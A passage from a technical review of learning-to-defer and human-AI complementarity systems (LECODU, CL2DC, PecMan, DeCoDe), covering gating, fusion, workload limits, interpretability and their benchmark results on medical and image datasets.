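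The confusion-matrix rule explains much of this decline. If a person is right half the time and spreads the errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, they are nine times as likely to choose a class when it is correct as when any other given class is correct. Their label can then change the AI's answer only if the AI's first choice is less than nine times as probable, by the AI's own estimate, as the person's choice. The limit is 36 times for someone who is right 80% of the time, and almost 180 for the average annotator in CIFAR-10H. A classifier that is right on 96% of the photographs probably leaves few on which the weakest annotators could change its answer.

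Comparisons at higher label counts make LECODU look better than it is. At 10,000 labels with 50% noise, the methods that defer to one person score about 50%, because they send every photograph to an annotator who is wrong half the time. In that test, these methods do best when they never defer, and they then score about as well as LECODU. In all five photograph tests, the best deferral method at 2,000 labels was the simplest one. It sends a person the cases where the classifier's confidence is lowest, much as Chow's rule does.

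Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of LECODU to see what each contributed. When annotators were wrong half the time, accuracy fell sharply if the classifier was trained without the noise-tolerant method, or if CROWDLAB was replaced with a random annotator's label or a majority vote. Limiting the system to one person per image lowered accuracy at every cost level when annotators were fairly reliable, but made little difference when they weren't. LECODU's high scores with very unreliable annotators therefore come mostly from the classifier and the consensus labels, and little from its choice of mode. When the researchers made up to 100 people available, accuracy peaked at between 3 and 10 people.

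The tissue results need more caution than the others. All three pathologists agreed on 986 of the 1,435 test patches, and two of the three agreed on the other 449. The paper gives no other information about the labels, so the correct answer for each patch seems to be the majority's label. If so, a system that asks all three pathologists and follows the majority is right by definition, and the 99.86% mainly measures how well LECODU reproduces their vote. It doesn't show whether the system would agree with a diagnosis established by other means.

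### When "AI alone" is not the AI's answer

The paper prints the gate's probabilities for five CIFAR-10H photographs, and in all five the gate assigns at least 0.90 to the AI-only option. The classifier and the system are both right on three of them. On the other two, the system correctly answers "car" where the classifier predicts "truck" (AI-only probability 0.93), and "bird" where the classifier predicts "frog" (0.90).

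All three human labels for the vehicle were "car", and two of the three for the other animal were "bird". But if LECODU works as its equations describe, it did not use these labels, because it replaces human labels with zeros when the gate chooses the AI alone.

The likely explanation is that the combiner processes every case, including those in AI-only mode, and nothing in its training requires it to repeat the classifier's first choice. If the classifier gives "truck" 0.52 and "car" 0.46, but most training images with similar probabilities had "car" as their consensus label, the combiner does best to answer "car". A simpler cause may also be that the researchers pass the classifier's probabilities through a Gumbel-softmax before the combiner receives them. If this step still added random noise during testing, it could swap two classes with similar probabilities.

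The same thing can happen in deferral. A single pathologist's label also goes through the combiner, which can change it if pathologists in the training data often gave that label wrongly. In LECODU, the name of a mode indicates which answers go into the decision, but the final label can differ from them. A hospital that wants to know who decided a case would have to record and compare the classifier's label, the pathologist's label and the final label. The later system by Zhang and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by using the combiner only in joint mode, so the classifier's or the expert's own answer is final in the other two.

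This may also help explain LECODU's result on tissue. At the setting in the middle columns, the system used 287 human labels on the 1,435 patches and classified about 225 more patches correctly than the classifier did. If human labels produced all of that gain, at least 78% of them would have had to correct an error, although the gate chooses patches without information about where the errors are. A combiner that corrects the classifier's recurring mistakes in AI-only mode gains accuracy without using any of those labels. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much each route contributed. Testing the combiner with only the classifier's output would separate the two contributions.

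### The three-way rule

In *Defer-and-Fusion*, Charusaie and colleagues show that learning to defer isn't optimal, given the information such systems have about the task and the person. They derive the best predictor for a system that can defer to one person or also use that person's answer in its own prediction. They report that this predictor does strictly better than deferral, in theory and in experiments. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) object that the work gives no formal analysis of the training method and doesn't limit how often the system consults the person.

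The best choice among the three modes follows from a short argument. Count an error as a loss of 1, and let $R_A(x)$, $R_H(x)$ and $R_J(x)$ be the chances of an error on case *x* if the AI, the person or the combiner gives the final answer. Let $c_H$ and $c_J$ be the costs of human-only and joint mode. The system's average loss is the average, over all cases, of the chosen mode's risk plus its cost. A choice on one case doesn't affect the loss on any other, so the gate minimises the average by taking, for each case, the mode with the smallest of

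$$R_A(x),\qquad R_H(x)+c_H,\qquad R_J(x)+c_J$$

If a hospital limits the number of cases that people see instead of setting a penalty for each one, the choices affect each other, because one case may use up the time another needs. Pugnana and colleagues solve this problem for a system that chooses between the AI alone and a combined answer. The gate should request human input on a case when the expected gain is above a threshold. This threshold plays the role of the penalty and is just high enough to keep the share of cases that people see within the limit.

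The tissue example can show all three quantities. Suppose the classifier gives each of 1,000 patches its usual probabilities of 0.46 for serrated, 0.44 for adenoma, 0.08 for normal and 0.02 for adenocarcinoma, and that these are correct. The invented pathologist below answers at the rates in the earlier table, calling 15% of adenomas and 90% of adenocarcinomas "adenocarcinoma".

| Pathologist's answer | Patches | Pathologist right | Ideal combiner's answer | Combiner right |
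|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Normal | 144 | 76 | Normal | 76 |
| Serrated | 391 | 322 | Serrated | 322 |
| Adenoma | 371 | 286 | Adenoma | 286 |
| Adenocarcinoma | 94 | 18 | Adenoma | 66 |
| Total | 1,000 | 702 | | 750 |

The AI alone would call every patch serrated and get 460 right. The risks are therefore 0.54 for the AI, 0.298 for the pathologist and 0.25 for the combiner. If a human answer adds a penalty of 0.10 in either mode, the totals are 0.54, 0.398 and 0.35, and the gate should choose joint mode. If the penalty is more than 0.29, the gate should leave these patches to the AI.

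### Does deferral still have a purpose?

In this example, the combiner is better than the pathologist only because it changes one of the four possible answers. An ideal combiner can always leave an answer as it is, so it is never less accurate than the person. If both modes cost the same, deferral can therefore tie with joint mode but never beat it. The two tie when none of the person's possible answers would be worth overruling. Pugnana and colleagues describe learning to defer as a special case of their approach, in which the combined model returns the person's label.

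Combining did less well in their tests on about 4,400 real chest X-rays. The simulated expert's answer, "healthy" or "not healthy", came from the judgements of at least three physicians per image. When the combined model received this answer, it did no better than deferral, and every method was barely more accurate than the expert alone. With only two classes, a combiner can improve on the expert only by choosing the AI's answer when the two disagree, which helps only if the combiner can identify the expert's errors.

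The combined model gained up to about 5% when it received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions. This comparison somewhat favours the combined model over deferral, because the shares reflect several physicians' judgements while a deferred answer reflects only one. The result still suggests that a combiner benefits more from knowing how sure people are than from a label alone, which agrees with the earlier finding that confidence ratings improve fusion.

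The argument that deferral is redundant assumes an ideal combiner, but a real one has to learn from examples. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for numerical predictions, such as temperatures, in a system that learns while in use. Before seeing an expert's answer, the system decides whether to buy it and how to correct it. For example, a forecaster whose predictions are always a few degrees too high becomes useful once the system has learned to subtract the difference. On four streams of test data, the method had lower total costs than seven others that used the experts' answers unchanged.

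But while the combiner is still learning to correct an expert's answers, a good expert can seem not worth asking. Suppose the AI has an expected loss of 0.30, the person 0.20, and an ideal combiner 0.12, and asking the person adds 0.08. Early in training, the combiner's loss is 0.24, so joint mode has a total of 0.32. A gate without deferral would leave these cases to the AI, collect no more answers, and never train the combiner well enough to reach the possible total of 0.20. A gate with deferral would keep asking the person, whose own total is 0.28, and each answer would also help train the combiner. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate a limit on the losses from unfinished corrections, and favour asking an expert whose corrected answers might still reduce the loss by more than asking adds.

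A strong combiner can also harm AI-only mode. One of Pugnana and colleagues' methods trains the combined model first, then trains the AI and the gate around it. The gate relied on the combined model so much that the AI learned its own task poorly. On simulated data, the system was less accurate than deferral when the AI had to handle at least 70% of cases. On the X-rays, adding a penalty for each human answer during training fixed most of the problem and raised accuracy by up to 16% when the AI handled 90% of cases.

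LECODU's combiner is also limited because it receives the classifier's probabilities but not the image. In the tissue example, it answers "adenoma" for all 94 patches that the pathologist calls adenocarcinoma, although 18 of them are cancers. Suppose the 20 cancers among the 1,000 patches share a visible feature that the classifier has missed, and the gate has learned to defer to the pathologist on patches with this feature. Deferring those 20 patches preserves the pathologist's 18 correct diagnoses and raises the total number of correct diagnoses from 750 to 768. A combiner that also receives the image, like the one Pugnana and colleagues use, could learn to follow the pathologist on the same patches without a separate mode for deferral.

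Whether the combiner is "ideal" also depends on how the system weighs errors. It gives up 18 correct cancer diagnoses to get 66 adenomas right, which is the best choice if all mistakes are equally bad. But if missing a cancer is more than about 3.7 times as bad as calling an adenoma cancer, the best combiner keeps the pathologist's answer, and joint mode is then no better than deferral on these patches.

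Joint mode may also require more resources. In the example, it makes 0.048 fewer errors per patch than deferral, so deferral is the better choice if the extra resources outweigh that gain. With fusion, the pathologist does the same work in both modes, but someone has to keep the combiner up to date as the staff and the classifier change. If joint mode is an assisted decision, the person has to read the AI's output as well as the case. The person also does the combining, and people often overrule good advice, so the argument that joint mode can't do worse than deferral no longer applies.

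Comparing LECODU with LECOMH gives a rough idea of how much deferral adds in practice. With 2,000 labels, LECODU was ahead by 0.05 to 0.62 points on the photographs and by 2.31 points on tissue. With 10,000 labels and 50% noise, LECOMH was ahead by 0.05 points. The two systems may differ in more than deferral, so these gaps can't be attributed to deferral alone. However, Zhang and colleagues later found that removing either deferral or joint mode from one system usually lowered its accuracy.

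Apart from accuracy, a reason to keep deferral is that a named pathologist has examined the patch, made the diagnosis and can explain it. In the tissue example, the classifier's first choice was serrated, the pathologist said adenocarcinoma, and the final answer was adenoma. If that answer is wrong, nobody made the diagnosis that the patient received. With deferral, somebody did, although the gate's reasons for choosing that pathologist may be unreadable, a problem that later gates built on named concepts are meant to solve. LECODU loses this advantage when it sends the pathologist's label through the combiner. Copying the label straight to the output would restore it, but might reduce accuracy.

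## Controlling workload and choosing the right expert, 2024 to 2026

A hospital usually knows how many scans its radiologists can read in a day. A designer who trains a gate with a penalty for each human answer has to guess which penalty will produce that number, and a slightly wrong penalty can miss it by a lot. In the earlier tissue example, joint mode lowered the chance of an error by 0.29 on each of 1,000 similar patches. With a penalty of 0.28, the best gate would send all of them to the pathologist, and at 0.30 it would send none. Real cases vary more, but when many offer a similar gain, a small change in the penalty can still change where the gate sends all of them.

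Zhang and colleagues report that coverage, the share of cases the classifier handles, often collapses to 0% or 100% in training after a small adjustment. Even a penalty for missing a coverage target can fail to prevent this. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) wanted a classifier to handle 20% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. It handled none of them when the penalty had a weight of 1, and all of them when the weight was 50. They then narrowed the range between the two weights, but training never reached the target.

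### Accuracy at different levels of coverage

An accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate a system is at each share of cases that the AI decides alone. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. In the earlier example with 100 patches, the AI alone scored 80, the gate that sent 20 patches to the pathologist scored 85, and the pathologist alone scored 75. If straight lines join these three points, the area is

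$$0.8\times\frac{75+85}{2}+0.2\times\frac{85+80}{2}=80.5$$

The area is convenient for comparing methods, but it gives every level of coverage the same weight. A hospital where people can read only 20% of the scans needs to know each method's accuracy at 80% coverage, and the method with the larger area may not be the more accurate one there.

Many researchers train a gate once and draw the whole curve afterwards. They run the gate on every test case, sort the cases by how strongly it favours a person, and defer cases from the top of the list until coverage falls to the desired level. Both Zhang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues object that a hospital has to route each scan as it arrives, so it can't sort them all first. It could instead set a threshold using last month's scans, but coverage would then drift whenever the mix of cases changed.

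Zhang and colleagues trained the same system on the tissue patches for 20% and for 60% coverage, then used sorting to draw a full curve for each version. The two curves were quite different, so a researcher who tries several versions and publishes the best curve makes the method look better than it is.

### A gate that names its experts

Zhang and colleagues posted CL2DC ("Coverage-constrained Learning to Defer and Complement with Specific Experts") in 2024 and published it in 2026. The system makes the target part of training. The galaxy image near the start comes from its tests. For three pathologists, its gate has seven options, which are the AI alone or one of the three pathologists with or without the AI. Unlike LECODU, it chooses specific people, and it needs so few options because it never consults more than one person per case. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since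 several specialists may take part in a real diagnosis.

The combiner receives the classifier's probabilities, the person's label and the person's identity, so it can learn that one pathologist tends to mistake adenoma for cancer and another doesn't. The classifier, gate and combiner all train together on consensus labels. Let $g_j$ be the gate's probability for option *j* on one image, $\ell_j$ the cross-entropy loss if that option gives the answer, and $\bar g_{AI}$ the gate's average probability for the AI alone over the *N* training images. The loss is

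$$L=\frac1N\sum_{\text{images}}\sum_j g_j\,\ell_j+\beta_k\big[\max(0,\ \varepsilon-\bar g_{AI})\big]^2$$

The first part averages the options' separate losses, weighted by the gate's probabilities, as Jacobs and colleagues did in 1991. For the patch that was really an adenoma, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.44 and the combiner gave it 0.70, so the AI-only loss is −log 0.44 = 0.82 and the joint loss is 0.36. The pathologist's label was wrong, which would make the human-only loss infinite. If a small correction limits that loss to 4.61 and the gate gives AI-only, joint and human-only decisions probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the weighted loss is 0.88. Moving more probability to the joint option lowers it.

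The second part is a penalty for falling short of the target coverage ε. Near the target, it discourages human answers much less than a fixed penalty per answer would. As the AI's average probability rises, the penalty falls at a rate of $2\beta_k(\varepsilon-\bar g_{AI})$, which shrinks to zero as the gate approaches the target. Suppose each case moved from a person to the AI adds 0.3 to the first part of the loss. Training then settles where this increase equals the reduction in the penalty, which leaves coverage 15 percentage points short of the target when $\beta_k$ is 1, but less than 1 point short when it is 20.

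The weight $\beta_k$ therefore grows during training, following the rule $\beta_{k+1}=\lambda(\beta_k+k)$. Starting from 1, it reaches about 22 after 200 rounds if λ is 0.1, about 200 if λ is 0.5, and nearly 20,000 if λ is 1. In tests on CIFAR-100, a λ of 1 clearly lowered accuracy at low coverage, and smaller values gave better results at almost every coverage level. The designer still has to choose λ, which affects how training proceeds but does not change the target.

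The constraint applies to the gate's average probability for the AI, whereas coverage is the share of cases in which that probability is the largest. The two can differ. In five galaxy examples from Zhang and colleagues, the AI's probabilities are 0.40, 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.80. Their average is 0.29, but the AI decides only one of the five cases, so coverage is 0.20. Over the whole galaxy test set, however, the average probability matched the coverage.

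The target is also only a minimum, because Zhang and colleagues expect an unconstrained gate to use the AI too little. If the AI is more accurate, this loss doesn't stop the gate from giving it every case. A hospital that wants doctors to see at least a tenth of its scans would also need an upper limit.

### How much the named experts add

Zhang and colleagues compared CL2DC with five other methods, all trained with the same coverage constraint. The table shows the areas, multiplied by 100, for CL2DC and its two closest competitors, LECODU and a 2023 method by Verma and colleagues that can defer to named experts but has no joint mode. For rough comparison, the "No gate" column shows the area for a system that sends randomly chosen images to the most accurate person. Its curve is a straight line, so its area is halfway between that person's accuracy and the AI's.

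| Images | People | No gate | Deferral to named experts | LECODU | CL2DC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | 3 simulated | – | 78.84 | 81.17 | 88.88 |
| Skin lesions | 2 simulated | – | 89.55 | 90.15 | 91.49 |
| Galaxies | 2 simulated | – | 92.38 | 92.67 | 93.57 |
| Colon tissue | 2 pathologists | 81.8 | 83.02 | 82.89 | 84.79 |
| Colon tissue | 3 pathologists | 85.8 | 87.93 | 85.71 | 88.91 |
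| Chest X-rays | 3 readers | 89.7 | 90.14 | 88.19 | 91.53 |
| Mouse bone | 8 annotators | 82.1 | 82.31 | 82.47 | 85.27 |

These areas come from the 2024 preprint, and the published version gives the same CL2DC figures for galaxies and mouse bone. CL2DC led the next best method by 0.9 points on the galaxies and 7.7 on CIFAR-100. Its other leads were between 1.0 and 2.8 points.

CL2DC has its largest lead on the test that suits it best. The test used three simulated experts, each always right on six or seven of the 20 broad groups in CIFAR-100 and wrong half the time on the rest. Together they covered all 20 groups, a neat division of knowledge that few real teams have. A system that always chose the right specialist, and gave the AI a random share of the photographs, would have an area of about 86.7. CL2DC therefore seems to have chosen the right specialist most of the time.

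With three real pathologists, one of whom was 99% accurate, LECODU did no better than sending random patches to that pathologist. CL2DC did about 3 points better. It beat plain deferral to named experts by only 1 point, so most of its gain over LECODU on this task came from choosing the right expert. The test labels for the real annotators are again majority votes, which favours any system that follows the person who most often agrees with the others.

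In these tissue tests, the classifier got 73% of the patches right, compared with 82% in LECODU's tests. Zhang and colleagues had re-split the collection so that patches from one slide never appeared in both training and testing. In LECODU's tests, the classifier may have benefited from training on tissue next to the test patches.

Removing either human mode lowered the area:

| | All three modes | Without human-only | Without joint |
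|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Galaxies | 93.57 | 92.80 | 92.37 |
| Mouse bone | 85.27 | 84.45 | 84.05 |

Deferral added about 0.8 points, perhaps because CL2DC's combiner, like LECODU's, never receives the image. Joint mode added about 1.2 points, but on mouse bone the version without it beat the version without deferral when coverage was above 60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fusion sometimes brought in one of the weaker annotators.

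They also varied the number of simulated experts on CIFAR-100 from 2 to 50. The area rose sharply with the third expert and soon levelled off, because the first two experts cover only about two thirds of the groups, the third covers the rest, and later experts repeat what the team already knows. A hospital deciding whether to add another reader to such a system should therefore look at what the current readers miss, since a new reader with high overall accuracy may still add little.

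### Limits on each person's load

A gating network that identifies the most accurate expert will tend to overload that person. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. They add that pay in radiology is often fixed, so the most accurate reader would get more work for the same money. CL2DC's constraint limits the total work assigned to people but not how it is divided among them.

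Nguyen and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that each person and the classifier handle. Their system uses deferral only. In each round of training, it estimates how suitable each person and the classifier are for every case. It then changes these estimates as little as possible to bring each average share within its limits, and trains the gate to reproduce the adjusted estimates. To make the adjustment, it multiplies each party's estimates by one factor, then rescales the estimates for each case to add up to 1.

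Suppose the best pathologist is over the limit and gets a factor of 0.5, while a colleague keeps a factor of 1. A patch with estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 stays with the best pathologist, because the estimates become 0.67 and 0.33. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, they change to 0.43 and 0.57, and the patch moves to the colleague. The overloaded pathologist keeps the patches where their advantage over the colleague is greatest.

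With all three pathologists available and about 25% of the patches left to the classifier, the gate without workload limits sent 46% of the patches to the most accurate pathologist, and overall accuracy was 97.42%. With equal loads, that pathologist's share fell to 26% and overall accuracy to 96.35%. Nguyen and colleagues consider the loss small, but errors rose from about 26 to 37 per 1,000 patches. Without the most accurate pathologist, and with about half the patches left to the classifier, equal loads lowered accuracy only from 90.13% to 89.69%. On the mouse bone images, equal loads raised accuracy. The annotators' accuracy there differed between the training and test images, so a gate without limits relied too much on whoever had been most accurate in training.

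The same method needs fewer human labels for training than most because it estimates the labels each expert did not provide. With 70% of the simulated experts' labels missing on CIFAR-100, the area fell from 75.4 to 71.2. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses a related constraint, the number of expert answers a system has to collect during training.

Workload limits fixed in training can't be changed when someone is ill, so a hospital using CL2DC or the method of Nguyen and colleagues would need a separately trained version for each staffing level. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, instead apply the limits when the cases arrive. They train one model to predict whether a given expert will be right on a given case, which requires only one expert's answer per training case. For each batch,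 such as a day's fraud alerts, a solver then looks for the assignment expected to produce the most correct answers while keeping each expert within their capacity for that day.

Assigning a whole batch of cases together can be much better than assigning them one at a time. Suppose two analysts can each take one alert. The first has a 0.95 chance of being right on alert A and 0.90 on alert B, and the second has 0.90 and 0.60. Giving alert A to the first analyst leaves alert B to the second, for 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 expected correct answers. Swapping them gives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. However, cases have to wait for the batch, which may be acceptable for bank applications but not for emergency scans.

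Alves and colleagues tested the method on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst and the classifier had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts. The method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It was significantly better than one-at-a-time assignment in five of six settings, but the two methods also predicted the analysts' accuracy differently, so the solver may not explain the whole difference. In the sixth setting, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, the method beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 tests. Its predictions of which analysts would be right were no better than chance in that setting, and a solver cannot correct for that.

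Alves and colleagues also argue against training the classifier jointly with the gate. Joint training can leave the classifier weak on the cases it normally defers, which it may have to decide when staff are absent. Routing can also be unfair to staff. If the system sends its hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's recorded accuracy falls. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply fresh training data.

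### When reviewers fall behind

Capacity can also change from minute to minute. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model whose doubtful answers join a queue for human review. Deferring one answer makes later ones wait longer, so the loss from deferral depends on the length of the queue. The system should defer when the expected loss from an AI error exceeds the total loss from adding a case to the queue.

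Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.05 for a review and 0.01 for each round a case waits. Reviewers finish a case in half of the rounds. The last case of the day waits one round on average if the queue is empty and 19 rounds if nine cases are ahead of it. The total penalty for deferring is then 0.06 or 0.24, so the system should defer if the AI's chance of being right is below 94% with an empty queue or below 76% with nine cases ahead. For cases earlier in the day, the calculation also has to include the delay that deferring them causes for later cases.

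The AI's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at first, and the system gets feedback on an answer only if a person reviews it. If the system overestimates accuracy at one level, it stops deferring those answers and never gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy, which rises as reviews come in. In an experiment with medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when reviewers kept up, but a large difference when they fell behind. The theory assumes that reviewers are always right, as Chow's rule does, and leaves out joint mode. Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, address the related problem of experts who join and leave while the system is learning.

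### Choosing among models as well as people

A classifier may be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others, and a gate that ignores this can leave the final decisions less accurate for the same groups. In 2026, Zhang, Masroor and their colleagues introduced PecMan, short for "People-Centred Medical Image Analysis", which trains a model for each group, such as men and women. The models share every layer except the last. Training requires knowing each patient's group, but afterwards the gate uses only the image.

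PecMan's gate gives each model and the clinician a weight between 0 and 1 instead of choosing from a list of modes. The weights need not add up to 1. In use, the system rounds each weight to 0 or 1, and a combiner merges the predictions of those with a weight of 1. In one example, the gate gave the model for men 0.21, the model for women 0.85 and the clinician 0.61. Rounding kept the model for women and the clinician, so the decision was joint. The clinician predicted "malignant", the model for women predicted "benign", and the combiner correctly output "benign". In another example, the weights were 0.76, 0.42 and 0.42, so the system used only the model for men.

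Two models and a clinician give eight on-off patterns: three AI-only, one human-only, three joint, and one in which every weight rounds to 0. The formula does not prevent this last pattern, in which the combiner receives no predictions.

The workload constraint has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues' formula requires the AI models' weights to add up to at least ε on average. But the weights are independent, so the gate could meet any target by using both the models and the clinician on every case. In the four printed examples at 50% coverage, the models' weights add up to 1.3 on average, and three of the four use the clinician. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the clinicians' share changed with the target, so their program may enforce more than the formula does.

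They also offer a theoretical argument for using several predictors at once. Let $L_j(x)$ be the expected loss of predictor *j* on case *x*, and let regret be the system's loss minus that of the best single predictor. If the combiner's loss is at most a weighted average of the predictors' losses plus some amount $\delta(x)$, then

$$\text{regret}(x)\le\sum_j w_j\big(L_j(x)-\min_i L_i(x)\big)+\delta(x)$$

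Suppose three predictors have losses of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30. A gate that wrongly picks the third has a regret of 0.20. With equal weights on all three, the bound is (0 + 0.02 + 0.20)/3, or about 0.07, plus δ. Using several predictors therefore limits the damage from a bad choice, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can be worse than a gate that picks the first predictor. They also expect using several to lower average regret when the gate is unsure, but the bound doesn't prove this. A gate that picked one of the three at random would have the same average regret of 0.07, without δ.

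For testing, they built a benchmark, FairHAI, from four public collections of medical images. Its accuracy measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A second measure is the AUC with a reduction when it differs between groups. For each measure, the table shows the area under its curve when plotted against coverage.

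| Images and groups | LECODU, AUC | PecMan, AUC | LECODU, adjusted for groups | PecMan, adjusted for groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skin lesions, by sex | 94.60 | 97.63 | 94.44 | 97.21 |
| Mammograms, by age | 92.12 | 92.91 | 88.63 | 89.70 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), by race | 91.20 | 93.01 | 90.96 | 92.22 |

On the fourth collection, CheXpert, PecMan's adjusted area was 93.54 and LECODU's was 92.12. PecMan had the best adjusted result on all four collections, but mostly because it was more accurate overall rather than because it had smaller gaps between groups. The adjustment for group differences lowered PecMan's area by 0.42 points on skin lesions and 0.79 on the chest X-rays in the table, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for LECODU. PecMan lost less than LECODU only on mammograms, 3.21 points against 3.49.

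The gate also often chose the model for the other sex. At 50% coverage on skin lesions, this happened in about 30% of the cases that went to one of the models. It did little harm because each model worked fairly well for the other group. Replacing the group models with a single model trained for fairness lowered the results on this collection, so having several models helped despite these errors.

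### What simulated experts leave out

The clinicians in FairHAI are all simulated, and they are right on 98% of the skin lesions and 95% of the chest X-rays. They are also right on 92% of the mammograms from patients aged 55 or younger and 98% of those from older patients. Their errors are random within each of these sets. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a simplified setting for comparing methods, not a model of how clinicians behave.

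Random human errors remove much of the problem a gate is supposed to solve. If a clinician is equally accurate on every skin lesion, the gate can't learn where the clinician is strong and only needs to find cases where the AI is weak. Random errors also favour fusion because, once the true class is known, they are unrelated to the model's errors, unlike the errors in the real answers that Kerrigan and colleagues measured.

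Alves and colleagues criticise the usual simulations for making errors depend on nothing, or on a single feature such as the image's class. Their simulated fraud analysts make errors that depend on many features of the application and on a model's score, so the assignment system has to learn which applications are hard for each analyst. These analysts were difficult to predict in some settings, which suggests that simpler simulations make routing look easier than it is. But the simulated analysts still follow a formula that the researchers chose, and nobody has shown that real analysts err in the same way.

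Real labels solve only part of the problem, because the pathologists in the tissue collection labelled every patch before any gate existed. Their accuracy in these tests can't fall when a gate sends them more patches or only the difficult ones. Nguyen and colleagues recommend equal loads partly because an overworked expert may make more mistakes, but tests on stored labels can't measure that benefit. The fall from 97.42% to 96.35% is therefore the effect of sharing the work equally if fatigue doesn't change the experts' accuracy.

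## Gates whose reasons a person can read, 2025 to 2026

Most of the gates described so far turn an image into a probability for each mode, so a pathologist cannot tell why the gate sent them a particular patch. Researchers now offer gates they call transparent or interpretable, but these words can refer to four different properties.

A gate that sends a photograph of a mole to a dermatologist may have readable inputs, such as scores for features like "irregular streaks" instead of pixel values. It may have a readable rule, such as "send every mole with irregular streaks to a person". It may also give a correct account of a single decision, which means that if the streaks are the stated reason, the gate would have left the same mole to the AI without them. Finally, a person may be able to change the routing by correcting an input or rewriting the rule.

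A gate that uses a neural network can combine readable inputs in ways that nobody can follow, and a clear explanation of a gate's decision can be wrong about what produced it.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Many readable gates build on the concept bottleneck model, which *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys. In this model, one network predicts named concepts from the image, and a second network predicts the label from those concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) gives the example of a bird classifier, which might first predict wing colour and beak shape. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that value, which may change the label. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

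The list of concepts limits how accurate the label can be. If two species have the same concepts, the second network can't distinguish them. Some designs therefore add what *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* calls residual connections, which bypass the concepts and carry other information from the image to the label, so the label depends partly on features that have no name.

A less visible problem is leakage, in which concept scores carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose two species always have striped wings. If researchers train both networks together, the first network can output 0.99 for "striped" on one species and 0.90 on the other, which lets the second network tell them apart. The labels improve, but the 0.90 now identifies the species instead of showing that the stripes are harder to see. If a gate sends the species scored 0.90 to a person, its explanation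 might be that the stripes were uncertain, which would be false.

When the two networks are trained separately, the second learns from the correct concepts, so training doesn't reward the first for leaking extra information through its scores. According to *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025), separate training is known to reduce accuracy slightly.

### How DeCoDe chooses a mode

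DeCoDe, a 2025 system by He and colleagues, turns an image into a set of hidden features and scores for named concepts. The classifier uses both to predict the label, but the gate receives only the concept scores.

A person can therefore read the gate's inputs but not its rule, because the gate is still a neural network. To explain a decision, someone could change one concept at a time and see when the mode changes. The hidden features may also reduce leakage, since they give the classifier another source for information the concepts leave out.

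DeCoDe's classifier uses hidden features that its gate doesn't receive, so the gate's reasons can differ from the classifier's. Suppose 100 moles have identical concept scores. The classifier gets 57 of 60 easy moles right but only 22 of 40 hard ones, while a dermatologist is right on 80% of both kinds. Sending the 40 hard moles to the dermatologist would raise the number of correct labels from 79 to 89. But the gate has the same input for all 100, so it has to treat them alike, and sending them all would add one correct label for 100 readings. The classifier's confidence, which Chow's rule uses, might separate the easy moles from the hard ones, but the gate doesn't receive that either.

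### What the training rule teaches

DeCoDe's training loss balances accuracy against human effort. It penalizes human-only and joint decisions equally, so human-only decisions would be redundant if the combiner used for joint decisions were ideal. The hard form of the training rule assigns one correct mode to each case: AI-only if the AI is right, human-only if only the person is right, and joint if neither is.

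In the earlier example with 100 tissue patches, this rule would label 80 patches as AI-only, 13 as human-only and 7 as joint. The gate would therefore learn when to choose joint mode only from patches that both the AI and the pathologist get wrong. With four tissue types, a combiner can correct some of these errors, as it did for the adenoma that the pathologist called adenocarcinoma.

It makes much less sense for Derm7pt, the skin-lesion dataset in DeCoDe's tests. Derm7pt has two classes, so if the classifier and the dermatologist are both wrong, they have given the same answer, and combining them usually raises the probability of that answer. Suppose the classifier gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.55, and a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time agrees. The confusion-matrix rule compares 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 with 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, so the fused probability of melanoma is 0.83. If the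 lesion is harmless, joint mode has raised the probability of the wrong answer from 0.55 to 0.83. Fusion can help when the two disagree, but the hard rule labels all of those cases AI-only or human-only.

The rule also relies on hindsight, because it labels each case by who turned out to be right. The gate has to choose before anyone knows that, using only how similar cases went. Suppose 100 lesions have the same concepts, with these invented results.

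| AI | Person | Lesions | Mode the rule teaches |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | AI-only |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | AI-only |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Human-only |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Joint |

A gate that learns these labels well assigns 0.60 to AI-only, 0.30 to human-only and 0.10 to joint, so it leaves all 100 lesions to the AI, which gets 60 right. The person would get 80 right, as would a combiner that repeated the person's answer. The gate therefore picks the least accurate of the three modes, even before any penalty for human work.

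This happens because the rule credits the AI with every case that both parties get right. A gate trained on it prefers deferral to AI-only when

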